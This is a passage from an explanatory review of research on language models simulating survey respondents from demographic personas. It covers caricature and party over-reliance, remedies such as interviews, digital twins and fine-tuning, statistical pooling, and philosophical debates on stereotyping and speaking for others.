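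The study also bears on whether instruction tuning causes caricature. Occhipinti and colleagues compared 11 models with and without it. Profiles brought the untuned models closer to every racial, gender and educational group, but moved the tuned models closer to some groups and further from others. This is more direct evidence than most earlier studies offered. However, the untuned models initially overrated offensiveness, and profiles lowered their ratings for almost any group. Part of their advantage may therefore be the same kind of coincidence, since a general drop in ratings could have brought them closer to the groups' own ratings.

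### When party outweighs everything else

Researchers can also use combined groups to test whether a model uses all of a person's labels or relies on one. In a draft paper dated January 2026, Shor and colleagues did this with 30 policy questions from a 2021 survey of more than 17,000 Americans. They found that the models relied heavily on party, and found much less evidence that the models used a person's other traits accurately.

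With Gemini 3 Flash, the median error in support for a policy was 6.7 points for the public as a whole, but 20 points for Democrats and 33 for Republicans. The errors for the two parties must have largely cancelled out in the total. Every model the draft lists had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats.

A model that relies on party should have particular trouble with people whose party is unusual for their race. According to the draft, performance deteriorates substantially for rarer groups such as Black Republicans. Its published figures for such groups, which come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, are mixed. The last column appears to show how often the model correctly predicted which side of a question the majority of a group took.

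| Group | People in the survey | Average error | Right majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 points | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 points | 90% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 points | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 points | 50% |

GPT-3.5 identified the majority view among Black Republicans no more often than chance, yet its average error was slightly smaller for them than for White Republicans. Both results are possible if Black Republicans were more evenly divided, because a smaller error would then be enough to make the model pick the wrong majority. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, which gives it a margin of error of about 9 points on an evenly divided question, so it may sometimes have the majority wrong too. The figures show that GPT-3.5 represented Republicans poorly, but they are weaker evidence that it was less accurate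 for Black Republicans because the combination is rare.

Personas whose traits rarely occur together, such as Black Republicans, are sometimes called incongruous. They are useful test cases because a model can do well on common combinations without using every label. For most Black respondents, "Black" and "Democrat" predict similar answers, so a model that ignores one of them loses little accuracy. Researchers can tell which label the model follows only when the labels predict different answers.

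The order of the labels may also matter. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the profiles of 200 people and shuffled the order of the facts 100 times, changing nothing else. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. Results varied by more than 10 points on 13 of the 30 questions.

These ranges make the effect look larger than it usually was, because they compare the two most extreme results out of 100. The standard deviation across orders was mostly about 2 points and never more than 4. Some of that variation could be random. If a model chose each of 200 answers by tossing a coin, its result would have a standard deviation of 3.5 points even if the order never changed. To isolate the effect of order, the researchers would need to repeat the same order many times and subtract the resulting variation. A model that represented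 the whole person should still give nearly the same answer whichever fact came first.

### Where the subdivision ends

The General Motors court refused to recognise Black women as a group partly because it feared an endless series of new protected classes, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". If Black women need separate treatment, so might older Black women, older Black women without a degree, and so on until each group contains one person. McCall describes a similar process in anticategorical research, where critics eventually challenge and divide every group. Some theorists go further and locate differences within a single person's identity.

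The number of groups grows quickly as traits are combined. The traits that Occhipinti and colleagues used (two genders, eight age bands, three racial groups and three levels of education) make 144 combinations. If their 971 raters were spread evenly, each combination would have fewer than seven people. An average text had only six ratings, so one or two people might represent a group defined by two traits. The researchers stopped at two traits because narrower groups had too few raters for a stable comparison.

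Survey simulations often combine many traits in one profile. The profiles used in *Necessary for What?* have 15 fields. Even if each field had only two possible values, there would be 32,768 different profiles, far more than the number of people in either of the paper's surveys. At that level of detail, nearly every profile describes one respondent, so no survey can show what people with that profile usually think.

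Recognising one combination of groups doesn't require recognising all of them. The General Motors plaintiffs asked the court to consider one combination, Black women, and had evidence that the company had treated them differently. The same test applies to survey research if, as Browne suggests, a difference between a narrow group and a broad one is a hypothesis. Dividing a group further is worthwhile if it reveals a difference that matters for the research question and there is enough data to measure it.

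A simple calculation shows how much data that takes. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate support for a policy among young women and can use either the average for all women or the answers of *n* young women. If the true figures for the two groups differ by *d*, using the average for all women gives a squared error of about *d*². Using the young women's own answers gives an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is their true level of support. The narrower group gives the better estimate when

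n > p(1 − p) / d²

For a question that divides young women evenly, the minimum sample depends on the real difference as follows:

| Real difference between the narrow and broad groups | People needed in the narrow group |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 7 |
| 10 points | 26 |
| 5 points | 101 |
| 2 points | 626 |

Large differences are worth measuring even in small groups, but a difference of 2 points rarely justifies another category. The calculation treats the average for all women as exact, and it depends on the difference *d*, which the researcher doesn't know in advance. Partial pooling handles the second problem by estimating how large such differences usually are. The method therefore still works when a group has been divided until it has only one member. The estimate for that person relies almost entirely on the broader groups, unless the researcher can ask the person directly.

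A language model's answers come without a sample size. Survey researchers can report that they interviewed 40 young women in the countryside, and readers can judge the estimate accordingly. A model will answer as a young woman in the countryside whether its training text contained thousands of such people or almost none. Each label added to the prompt makes the answer sound more specific without showing whether more evidence supports it.

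## Tested ways to reduce caricature

Researchers have tried to reduce caricature by asking for the answer in a different way, telling the model much more about the person, and training it on real people's answers.

### Asking for the whole distribution

The easiest remedy is to ask a model what share of a group would choose each answer, instead of asking it to answer as one member. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes a test in which Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto compared three ways to get a group's opinions from a model: reading the probabilities it computed, drawing many separate answers, and having it write out percentages. The written percentages came closest to the human figures. Models that could describe a group's opinions accurately often failed to reproduce them when answering as one person at a time.

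Chen and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how asking for percentages affected population totals. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. On the American questions, asking for percentages reduced it from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023, depending on the model. On the international questions, it fell from 0.27–0.38 to about 0.04 for every model except the smallest.

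On both surveys, the models' percentages were still less informative about individuals than the study's lookup table of past answers, giving a lower probability to the answer each person had chosen. In the typical comparison, demographic traits also still explained too much of the variation, although the measure used, η², is hard to interpret for this kind of prompt.

A researcher who needs individual respondents can draw their answers at random from the percentages the model gives for each question. This restores disagreement on each question. But if each answer is drawn separately, a person's opinions would be too weakly correlated among people with the same profile, whereas simulated opinions are usually correlated too strongly.

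### Names and interview formats

Wang and colleagues tested whether names work better than labels, using two distinctive names each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. With names, the models' answers about politics and life in America often moved closer to what Black participants wrote about themselves. Exceptions included Black men on Llama 2, and names helped less for the White personas. Names are also a poor way to convey age or disability.

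Lutz and colleagues compared nine types of prompt. Using names and using an interview format both led to less stereotyped self-descriptions, a closer match with survey opinions, and smaller differences in quality between groups.

These prompts may help the model represent the group more accurately, or they may make the group label affect its answers less, which would also remove stereotypes. A weaker effect could even improve the survey match, since Ratto found that the overall average was more accurate than models' group-specific answers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to check whether names bring the gaps between groups closer to their real size or just make them smaller.

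Users who only want a wider range of reactions to an idea may not need demographic labels. Wang and colleagues compared these labels with personality types, astrological signs and short invented biographies that mentioned, for example, a cat named George. For three of the four models, the biographies produced the widest range of answers. One of the measures overstated this advantage, because the models often worked irrelevant details from the biography into their answers.

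### Raising the temperature

Raising a model's temperature makes unlikely answers more common, whether or not real people give them. At a temperature of 2, for example, a 90% chance of saying yes falls to 75%. That makes the model more accurate if 60% of the group would say yes, but less accurate if the original 90% was right.

Raising the temperature can add meaningless variety to free-text answers. Wang and colleagues tried GPT-4 at temperatures of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. Its answers contained as many unusual words and phrases as human answers only at 1.4, where much of the text was nonsense. Even at 1.4, GPT-4's answers were less varied than human answers on the other three measures, which were based on meaning and on ratings of the answers.

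A lower temperature may work better for telling people apart. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng and colleagues tested simulations of particular people at several temperatures. The average correlation between simulated and real answers was 0.197 at 0.7 and 0.232 at 0, the best result of any version they tried. The random variation at the higher temperature made the simulated people differ more, but not in the ways the real people did.

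### Interviews and survey answers from real people

A model can only reproduce differences within a group if it has some information about them. One way to provide that information is to write a life story for each simulated person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) cites Anamnesis, a system whose narrative backstories produced opinion distributions closer to the human ones than ordinary persona prompts did.

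Another approach starts from what real people say about themselves. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults, who each spent about two hours talking to an AI voice interviewer. It asked about their lives and views on society, and based its follow-up questions on their answers. The participants also wrote a short paragraph about themselves, answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

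The researchers first simulated these people with GPT-4o, then repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5. The results below are from Claude Opus 5.5. They gave the model either a person's demographic traits, a paragraph the person had written about themselves, their survey answers, their interview, or both the interview and the survey answers. They always withheld the answers the model had to predict and dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions.

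On 150 General Social Survey questions, the simulations based on demographic traits matched people's answers 60.4% of the time, barely better than the 59.3% achieved by giving everyone the sample's most common answer. Simulations based on interviews alone matched 69.4% of the time, and those based on both interviews and survey answers matched 72.8%. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Using interviews and survey answers together therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5%, while using demographic traits closed about 5% of it.

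The combined information also made the simulated population more realistic:

| Measure | Demographic traits | Interview and survey answers | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in a question's mean, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between pairs of answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

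The last row comes closest to measuring caricature. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so ideology explains very roughly 32% of the variation in attitudes in the demographic simulation, 14% in the combined one and 7% among real people. Together with the overall spread, these figures suggest that the spread of attitudes among people with the same ideology was about 60% of its real size in the demographic simulation and 83% in the combined one.

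The researchers also tested whether a simulation was closer to the person or to the demographic stereotype. The combined simulation matched the real person's answers 73% of the time and the demographic simulation's answers 69% of the time. In their second survey, the real people matched the demographic simulation only 60% of the time. The extra information made the simulation reflect the individual more, but its answers were still more typical of the person's demographic profile than the real answers were.

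The short self-written paragraphs didn't help. Answers from simulations based on them varied even less than those from the demographic simulations. They matched the demographic simulation's answers 75% of the time and the actual person's 59.7% of the time, so the model seems to have treated a paragraph in someone's own words much like a list of labels.

Most of the benefit of an interview came from its facts. A bullet-point summary kept 91% of the full interview's advantage over demographic traits, and 74% of the advantage remained after a random 80% of the transcript was removed. The interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and provided a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Part of the improvement therefore came from finding or deducing answers that people had already given. This is a legitimate way to predict their responses, but it doesn't show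 that the model understood their group any better.

The results were weaker for differences between groups. Each of the five experiments tested whether a change, such as describing a harm as intentional, affected people's responses. Park and colleagues compared the size of these effects between groups divided in six ways, including by gender, race, age and education. The typical difference between groups was 5.5 times its real size in the demographic simulation and 2.1 times in the combined one. Of the 12 group differences found in the combined simulation, 11 were not statistically detectable among the participants. The ratios are rough because the participants showed only two clear differences out of 30, about as many as chance would produce.

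Nor did the remedy help with everything. Real people's choices in the economic games were no easier to predict from interviews than from demographic traits. The benefit also depends on the model, since GPT-4o's demographic simulations had shown little loss of spread in the first place. And the method requires a two-hour interview with each person, so it cannot replace recruiting members of a group that is hard to reach. (Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people.)

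### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

Peng and colleagues gave digital twins a harder test. They built each twin from a person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and demographic traits. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and the sharing of misinformation. The main version of the twins used GPT-4.1.

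The extra answers made almost no difference to accuracy, which the study scored from 0 to 1 by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. Twins with all the answers scored 0.748, and twins with only 14 demographic traits scored 0.746. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. However, the average correlation with people's answers rose from 0.145 with demographic traits to 0.197 with all the answers.

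Accuracy measures how close each twin's answer is to the person's, while correlation measures how well the twins' answers track differences between people, so one can improve without the other. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that answer 3 for both are wrong by one point each, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

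The researchers then looked for patterns in the errors and identified five distortions.

| Distortion | How the study measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | Spread of answers among twins and people | Twins varied less on 154 of 164 outcomes |
| Stereotyping | Average distance of a twin's answers from a demographics-only twin's and from the person's | 0.132 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
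| Representation bias | Accuracy for different groups | Higher for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate politics |
| Ideological biases | Average views of people and technology | Twins trusted people more and were more accepting of hiring algorithms |
| Hyper-rationality | Questions with a correct answer, and tests of reasoning | Twins knew too much and reasoned too well |

The stereotyping result is less conclusive than it looks. Two simulations run on the same model share its general errors, so their answers will be close to each other whatever information they receive. People's answers also vary randomly in ways no simulation could predict, which moves them further from the simulations' answers. Park and colleagues partly corrected for this by comparing only answers that people gave both times. On those answers, simulations based on interviews alone or surveys alone were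 slightly closer to the person than to the demographic simulation, though the reverse tended to be true on the full set.

The two studies used different models, but their disagreement probably also comes partly from the questions they asked. Park and colleagues often predicted one social attitude from others, while Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, where personality scores and reasoning tests may be of little use for predicting a person's answers. Additional information about a person seems to help when it is relevant to the question, and adding more does not make up for a lack of relevance.

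### What the 3% and 54% figures measure

Ahn and colleagues examined how much of the variation between individuals these simulations capture. The first version of their paper reported 3.05%, compared with 53.6% for a human retest. The 3.05% comes from 1,728 people in the digital-twin study by Peng and colleagues. That version of the paper covered four datasets with more than 400,000 participants, nearly all of them from SocSci210, which combines 210 social science studies.

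To calculate it, the researchers subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the person's answer and the twin's. If people average 70 on a question, a person who answers 80 has a deviation of +10, and a twin that answers 72 has a deviation of +2. The score is the squared correlation between the two sets of deviations:

R² = [correlation(person's answer − human average, twin's answer − human average)]²

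To score well, a twin has to predict who will answer higher or lower than other people, not just which questions get high answers in general.

The retest figure is a ceiling based on people who answered the same questions twice. If each answer combines a stable opinion with passing noise, the correlation between the two occasions equals the stable share of the variation, and no prediction can explain more than that share. With revised methods, Ahn and colleagues found a ceiling of 61.2%, while the best version of the twins scored 4.44%. On a separate set of 49 survey questions, twins scored 5.28%.

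A person's own earlier answer is also noisy, so as a prediction of the later answer it would score 0.612², or about 37%, which is below the 61.2% ceiling. The twins' 5.28% is about a seventh of that 37%, still poor, but less so than the comparison with 61.2% suggests. The score in the digital-twin study is also low partly because of errors in the twins' averages. Measuring the twins' deviations from their own average for each question raises the 4.44% to 5.70%.

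The paper also explains why a richer profile may help so little. On the 49 questions, people's general tendency to answer high or low accounted for only 6.4% of the variation in their deviations. Stable reactions to particular questions accounted for 54.8%, and the rest was noise. A profile can only help with reactions related to something it records, and the twins captured about a tenth of the question-specific variation. They did much better on ten policy questions than on the others.

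These results also cast doubt on the high accuracy that some earlier studies reported. The digital twins in Toubia and colleagues' study achieved 89.0% of people's own retest accuracy by Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction, but predicting the average human answer for everyone achieved 92.6%. That prediction uses no information about the individual and removes all variety within groups. The simulations in Park and colleagues' study were clearly more accurate than predicting the most common answer, so the finding may not apply to newer models given more relevant information.

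### Training on people's answers

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, in this case survey questions paired with human answers. According to Chen and colleagues, Cao and colleagues had earlier trained models to match the distribution of answers in different countries. This improved predictions for groups, but the models still had difficulty with cases outside their training.

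*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tested three models on 63 personas from the World Values Survey, defined by country, sex, age and education. It then trained the models on the five personas with the largest errors, using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training needed fewer than 1,200 examples and 15 minutes on one processor.

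For Bielik, a Polish model, this training reduced the error by 16.8%, and all five trained personas improved. But the personas with the largest errors changed from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people. Checking only the five trained personas would have missed this change.

Training may also teach a model about particular questions without teaching it about people. Ahn and colleagues compared Socrates with GPT-4o-mini, using the same measure of individual variation as before. Socrates is a version of Qwen2.5 14B that its developers trained on 170 of the 210 studies in SocSci210, and GPT-4o-mini had no such training.

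| Model | Studies used to train Socrates | Studies left out of its training |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates, trained to predict people's answers | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Socrates, trained to prefer people's answers to alternatives | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.50% | 1.77% |

The advantage disappeared on new studies. An untrained version of the same model would make a cleaner comparison, but the fall from 7.57% to 0.73% doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini.

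Fine-tuning can also restore variety in a model's answers without matching them to the right people, so checking only the spread of answers can favour a worse simulation. In the digital-twin study, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 came closer to the human spread, but its score for individual variation fell from 4.44% to 2.31%, and its average error in a question's mean rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

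Park and colleagues had better results with Qwen3.5 27B, which they trained on some participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the target questions, then tested on other participants. Its accuracy on the General Social Survey rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, and its survey answers were less distorted than the combined Claude simulation's on all six measures. The training covered the same questions as the test, though with different people, which may explain why the model succeeded where Socrates failed. The same training with only demographic traits reached just 62.2%, so the additional information about each person also mattered.

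### An ordinary statistical model with the same data

Anyone with enough human answers to fine-tune a language model could also fit a conventional statistical model to them. Park and colleagues did this with gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many simple rules such as "if the person attends church weekly, raise the estimate". The table compares all these methods on the 150 survey questions.

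| Method | Information about the person | Learned from other people's answers to the question? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | None | Yes | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Demographic traits | No | 60.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Demographic traits | Yes | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Survey answers | No | 69.3% |
| Decision trees | Survey answers and demographic traits | Yes | 72.6% |
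| Claude Opus 5.5 | Interview and survey answers | No | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Interview and survey answers | Yes | 75.2% |

The information about the person made more difference than the choice of method. With survey answers, the decision trees beat Claude by about three points. The fine-tuned model did better than the trees, but it had also received the interviews, so its lead doesn't show that a language model makes better use of the same data. The main practical advantages of a language model are that it can read an interview and attempt a question that nobody has answered yet.

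The trees also show how much distortion comes from prediction itself, since any method that gives its best guess for each person will make people with similar information look too alike. The trees' answers had 85% of the human spread, and the correlations between pairs of answers were 1.45 times as strong as in the human data. For Claude, the correlations were 1.74 times as strong with interviews and survey answers, and 2.83 times as strong with demographic traits. Claude therefore added relatively little distortion when it had the richer information.

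An old survey may estimate population totals better than any of these simulations. Park and colleagues compared their participants' answers with answers to the 2022 General Social Survey and found that about 7% would have to change for the two distributions to match. The figure was 11% for the simulation that used interviews and survey answers, and 24% for the one that used demographic traits.

### The remedies compared

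The table shows the results for each remedy on the three outcomes that matter most for caricature. Most trials measured spread across the whole sample instead of within each group, and the table marks those results as "overall". A blank cell means these trials provide no clear result for that outcome.

| Remedy | Population totals | Between-group gaps | Within-group spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a distribution | Much closer | Traits still explain too much in most comparisons | |
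| Names or interview format | | Closer match with each group's opinions, but no separate figure for gaps | |
| Higher temperature | | | More varied wording, but less variety of meaning than in human answers |
| Life-story prompts | Closer than with ordinary personas | | |
| Interviews with survey answers | Average error halved | Link with ideology much weaker, but still too strong | Rises from about 60% to 83% of the real spread among people with the same ideology (estimate) |
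| Digital twins built from survey answers | Averages off by 0.35 standard deviations | Exaggerated in Pew's tests | Too narrow on 94% of outcomes (overall) |
| Fine-tuning on human answers | Better on trained questions, worse on new ones in the digital-twin study | About 0.7 times the real size in five experiments | Closer to human spread (overall), but not always for the right people |
| Ordinary statistical model | Slightly closer than interviews with survey answers | Too small in *Necessary for What?*, but closer than most language models' | 85% of human spread (overall) |

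## How a system should represent a person from group information

The most effective remedies give a model more facts about each person, but a system may know only a few labels. Suppose the person is a young Black Republican woman, and the question is whether she supports free school lunches for all children. The right response depends on whether the system is being asked to describe her group, estimate her own view, speak as her, or talk with her.

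### Three tasks with different standards

A journalist might ask a language model what young Black Republican women think of a proposal. This is a question about a group, so the reply should accurately reflect the range of answers real members give. A good reply gives the share who support the proposal, the evidence for that figure and how far off it might be.

A campaign might want to estimate whether a particular woman supports a proposal without asking her. The system should start with the share of her group that supports it, then adjust for whatever else it knows about her. Such estimates are usually judged by calibration: of all the people the system gives a 75% chance of supporting the proposal, about 75% should support it.

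If a novelist wants her as a character, the character can oppose the proposal even if most of the group supports it, so the test is whether she has reasons and interests beyond her labels. If a company generates thousands of such characters, the mix of their views matters again. If she is the one using the system, it doesn't need to estimate her view, because she can say what she thinks. Her identity should then affect the reply only when it bears on her question, such as when she asks which scholarships she can apply for.

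How much a demographic profile helps a model depends on the task. In *Necessary for What?*, models that already had eight of a person's answers predicted that person's other answers only slightly better when they also received a demographic profile. The profile improved estimates for the population and its subgroups, but for the open-weight models most of that improvement remained when the researchers replaced it with a census record or an invented persona. Only comparisons between groups required the respondent's own profile.

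### Estimating a small group with help from larger ones

Suppose a survey reaches ten young Black Republican women, and nine of them support free lunches. Adding up the separate effects of age, race, sex and party predicts 70% support. Ten people are too few to establish that support in the whole group is 90%. But the 70% prediction assumes that the effects simply add, and the separate figures for each trait are consistent with a wide range of support in the combined group.

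Partial pooling combines the two by treating the prediction as if it were a number of extra respondents. If it counts as 30 people, the estimate is

(9 + 0.70 × 30) / (10 + 30) = 30 / 40 = 75%

If 90 of 100 women had supported the proposal, the prediction would matter less and the estimate would be 85%.

The number 30 should come from the prediction's record. An analyst can check how far additive predictions have missed the truth for other combined groups. If the typical miss is *s* and the prediction is *p*, one standard method (which assumes that the true figures follow a beta distribution) gives the prediction the weight of

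p(1 − p) / s² − 1

people. A weight of 30 corresponds to a typical miss of about 8 points. If additive predictions typically missed by 20 points, this one would count as only about four people, and the estimate for these women would be 84%.

A language model's guess could also serve as the prediction, weighted in the same way. Shor and colleagues found a median error of 33 points for Gemini 3 Flash on Republicans. With an error that large, a guess should get about as much weight as one interview, unless the errors all run in one direction and the analyst can correct for them.

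The 75% is itself uncertain, and under the same assumptions the true share of supporters probably lies between about 60% and 87%. Even if it is exactly 75%, one in four of these women opposes the proposal. A system that reports a single number should make clear that these are separate kinds of uncertainty, because more interviews would narrow the range but wouldn't reduce the disagreement among the women.

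Pollsters use partial pooling on a large scale in multilevel regression with poststratification, which Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little introduced in 1997. The regression estimates support in every combination of traits, including those with few or no respondents, by also using data from similar groups. Poststratification then weights each estimate by the number of people in the population with that combination. For example, if Black women make up 5% of young Republican women, and 75% of the Black women and 55% of the others support free lunches, overall support is 56%. The raw average from a survey that interviewed equal numbers of both would be 65%.

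The method requires a count of the people with each combination of traits. The US census counts young Black women but doesn't record party, so the number of Republicans among them has to come from another survey, which adds its own error. For a combination with no respondents, the estimate depends entirely on the regression's assumptions.

### Updating on facts about one person

Once the system has another fact about the woman, it should update the group estimate using Bayes' rule. To do this, it converts the starting probability to odds, then multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the new fact is for a supporter than for an opponent.

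Take two groups in which 60% and 40% support the proposal, and suppose that a member of each group has said that the government spends too much on schools. If 40% of opponents say this and 10% of supporters do, the remark is four times likelier to come from an opponent. The odds of support in the first group fall from 1.5 to 0.375, which is a probability of about 27%. In the second group, they fall from 0.67 to 0.17, or about 14%. Further facts of the same strength have this effect:

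| Facts that point to opposition | Person from the 60% group | Person from the 40% group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| One | 27% | 14% | 13 points |
| Two | 9% | 4% | 5 points |
| Three | 2% | 1% | 1 point |

As a system learns more about a person, the person's group matters less to its answer. The estimate for the young Black Republican woman started at 75%, and the same remark would lower it to 43%, so one sentence from her would reverse the best guess.

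The gap doesn't always narrow, though. If one fact points to opposition and an equally strong one points to support, the two people are back at 60% and 40%. If two groups start at 90% and 80%, one fact pointing to opposition lowers them to 69% and 50%, widening the gap from 10 points to 19. The gap reliably closes only when the evidence about the person becomes nearly conclusive.

The calculation also assumes that each fact adds something new and means the same in both groups, though neither is guaranteed. Many Republicans may say that the government spends too much, so the remark may distinguish supporters from opponents less well among Republicans than among the public as a whole. A system that applied the public's ratio to a Republican would count part of the same evidence twice, once through the party label and once through the remark.

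Language models tend to follow labels, so a system can't rely on them to make this adjustment on their own. Giving the model more facts about a person also reduces that person's privacy. In the Pew sample that *Necessary for What?* used, four demographic fields singled out 0.1% of respondents, and the eight earlier answers in the prompt singled out 18%. The fields and answers together singled out 90%.

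### Whether an accurate statistical belief can wrong someone

Even a calibrated estimate might be an objectionable way to treat a person. In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson proposes two conditions for doing so. First, someone who judges a person should give reasonable weight to available and relevant evidence of how that person has used her autonomy to shape her life. Second, judgements about her choices should not disparage her capacity to make them.

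A campaign would fail the first condition if it had the woman's published essay against free lunches but still recorded her as a supporter because of her race. A simulation that always presents a character's Republican vote as a rebellion against her family might fail the second, because it treats her politics as needing a special explanation. The woman chose her party but not her race or age, so on Eidelson's account, giving weight to her party respects her choices in a way that relying on her race does not. Giving weight to party can still produce a caricature, as it does in models that exaggerate partisan differences.

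A common reply is that every judgement about a person relies on generalisations, as the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). Even inferring the woman's present opinion from her essay assumes that people usually keep the views they publish. Eidelson can accept this, since he objects to neglecting evidence of a person's choices and not to statistics as such. But his condition covers only evidence that is reasonably available, so a system that could ask her and doesn't may still satisfy it.

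Other philosophers argue that a belief itself can wrong someone even when the evidence supports it. They often discuss a case from 1995, when the Black historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at his club in Washington. A white woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the Black men in the building may well have been staff, so statistics could have supported her guess.

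In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Rima Basu argues that Franklin would have a complaint about the belief itself as well as the order to fetch a coat. People care what others think of them, and they apologise for thoughts as well as actions. Sarah Moss reaches a related conclusion in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018). She argues that people often have a moral duty to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to a generalisation, and that someone who ignores that possibility doesn't know that Franklin is an attendant. Moss applies this to probabilities too, so believing only that "he is probably an attendant" doesn't automatically solve the problem.

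Georgi Gardiner replies in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018) that morality needn't change the standards for belief. If most Black men in the club are staff, the evidence makes it highly probable that Franklin is one, but it doesn't justify believing outright that he is. On this view, the woman either believed more than her evidence justified or did something wrong besides believing it, such as treating him rudely or paying attention only to his race. Tamar Gendler had earlier pointed out that a person who refuses to learn such frequencies gives up accurate information about the society they live in.

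It is doubtful whether a language model has beliefs in the sense this debate requires, but its users do, and they form some of them from its output. The dispute also matters less for the wording of an answer than for the theory behind it. Basu, Moss and Gardiner could all object to "she supports free lunches" when the only evidence is her group. "About three-quarters of women like her support them, and she may not" fits the evidence and allows for her being an exception. Basu and Moss might still object if, for instance, the campaign used that sentence to decide that she wasn't worth talking to.

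### Speaking for others

When a model writes "As a young Black Republican woman, I believe…", it estimates such a woman's opinion and also speaks in her place. The philosopher Linda Alcoff analysed this practice among people in *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991). She argues that who is speaking affects what the words mean and how listeners receive them, and that privileged people who speak for less privileged people have often helped keep them silent.

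One of her examples resembles a persona prompt. Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author, wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. In 1988, a group of Native writers asked her to "move over" because her books were disempowering for Native authors, and she agreed. Their complaint didn't depend on errors in her books, and even a perfectly accurate simulation could raise the same problem if companies and researchers stopped paying to hear from the people it imitates.

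Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson apply the argument to language models. They point to research in which sighted people wear blindfolds to simulate blindness, although people in blindfolds don't interact with the world as blind people do. They also note that caretakers and relatives who spoke for autistic people have favoured medical treatment, while autistic people's own preference for accommodation and less stigma was neglected. They add that people who use persona prompts assume identity is the relevant difference between people without first showing that it is.

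Alcoff rejects the rule that people should speak only for themselves, because it would let the powerful avoid responsibility for others and because she doubts that anyone can speak without affecting how others are seen. She recommends that people first examine why they want to speak for others, how their own position affects what they say, whether they are accountable for it, and what effects their words are likely to have. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson similarly accept that simulation may be defensible when it supplements human participants, as in a pilot study, when a study would otherwise cost too much, or when the material could distress real participants.

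Simulation can also be defended on the grounds that researchers who can't afford to interview enough young Black Republican women will usually report them under "women" or "Republicans", which is also a way of speaking for them. An estimate that is labelled as one and draws on the few interviews available, say ten, may represent them better, and it doesn't need to be written in the first person.

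### When ignoring a difference is the mistake

Giving every group the same answer is an error when the groups really differ, even though it is the easiest way to avoid stereotypes. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that AI research has concentrated on only one side of this problem. Of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models, 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault, so a model can pass them by ignoring group membership. Their examples of the resulting errors include Google's Gemini producing racially diverse Nazis and recommending the English actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China.

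They also give more serious reasons. If a system ignores past discrimination, people may attribute present inequalities to innate differences. In medicine, a model that doesn't consider race can be worse at correcting racial disparities. Some laws also require distinctions between groups. An American shop that bans headwear may forbid an employee to wear a baseball cap, but must make reasonable accommodation for a hijab.

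Their benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four sets are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts such as which groups are underrepresented in an occupation. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on values, such as which of two insults does more harm. The results give two scores:

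difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where the groups should be treated alike)

Both scores are needed because a model that always distinguished between the groups, and picked the right group whenever a distinction was called for, would score 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness.

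Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on the older fairness tests but seldom reached 0.75 on the new measures of difference awareness and contextual awareness, where guessing would score about 0.33. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling three of the larger models to be unbiased made difference awareness worse in nearly every case. A model could correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then deny it when told to be unbiased. Prompts that encouraged distinctions led models to make more correct distinctions but also more unwarranted ones.

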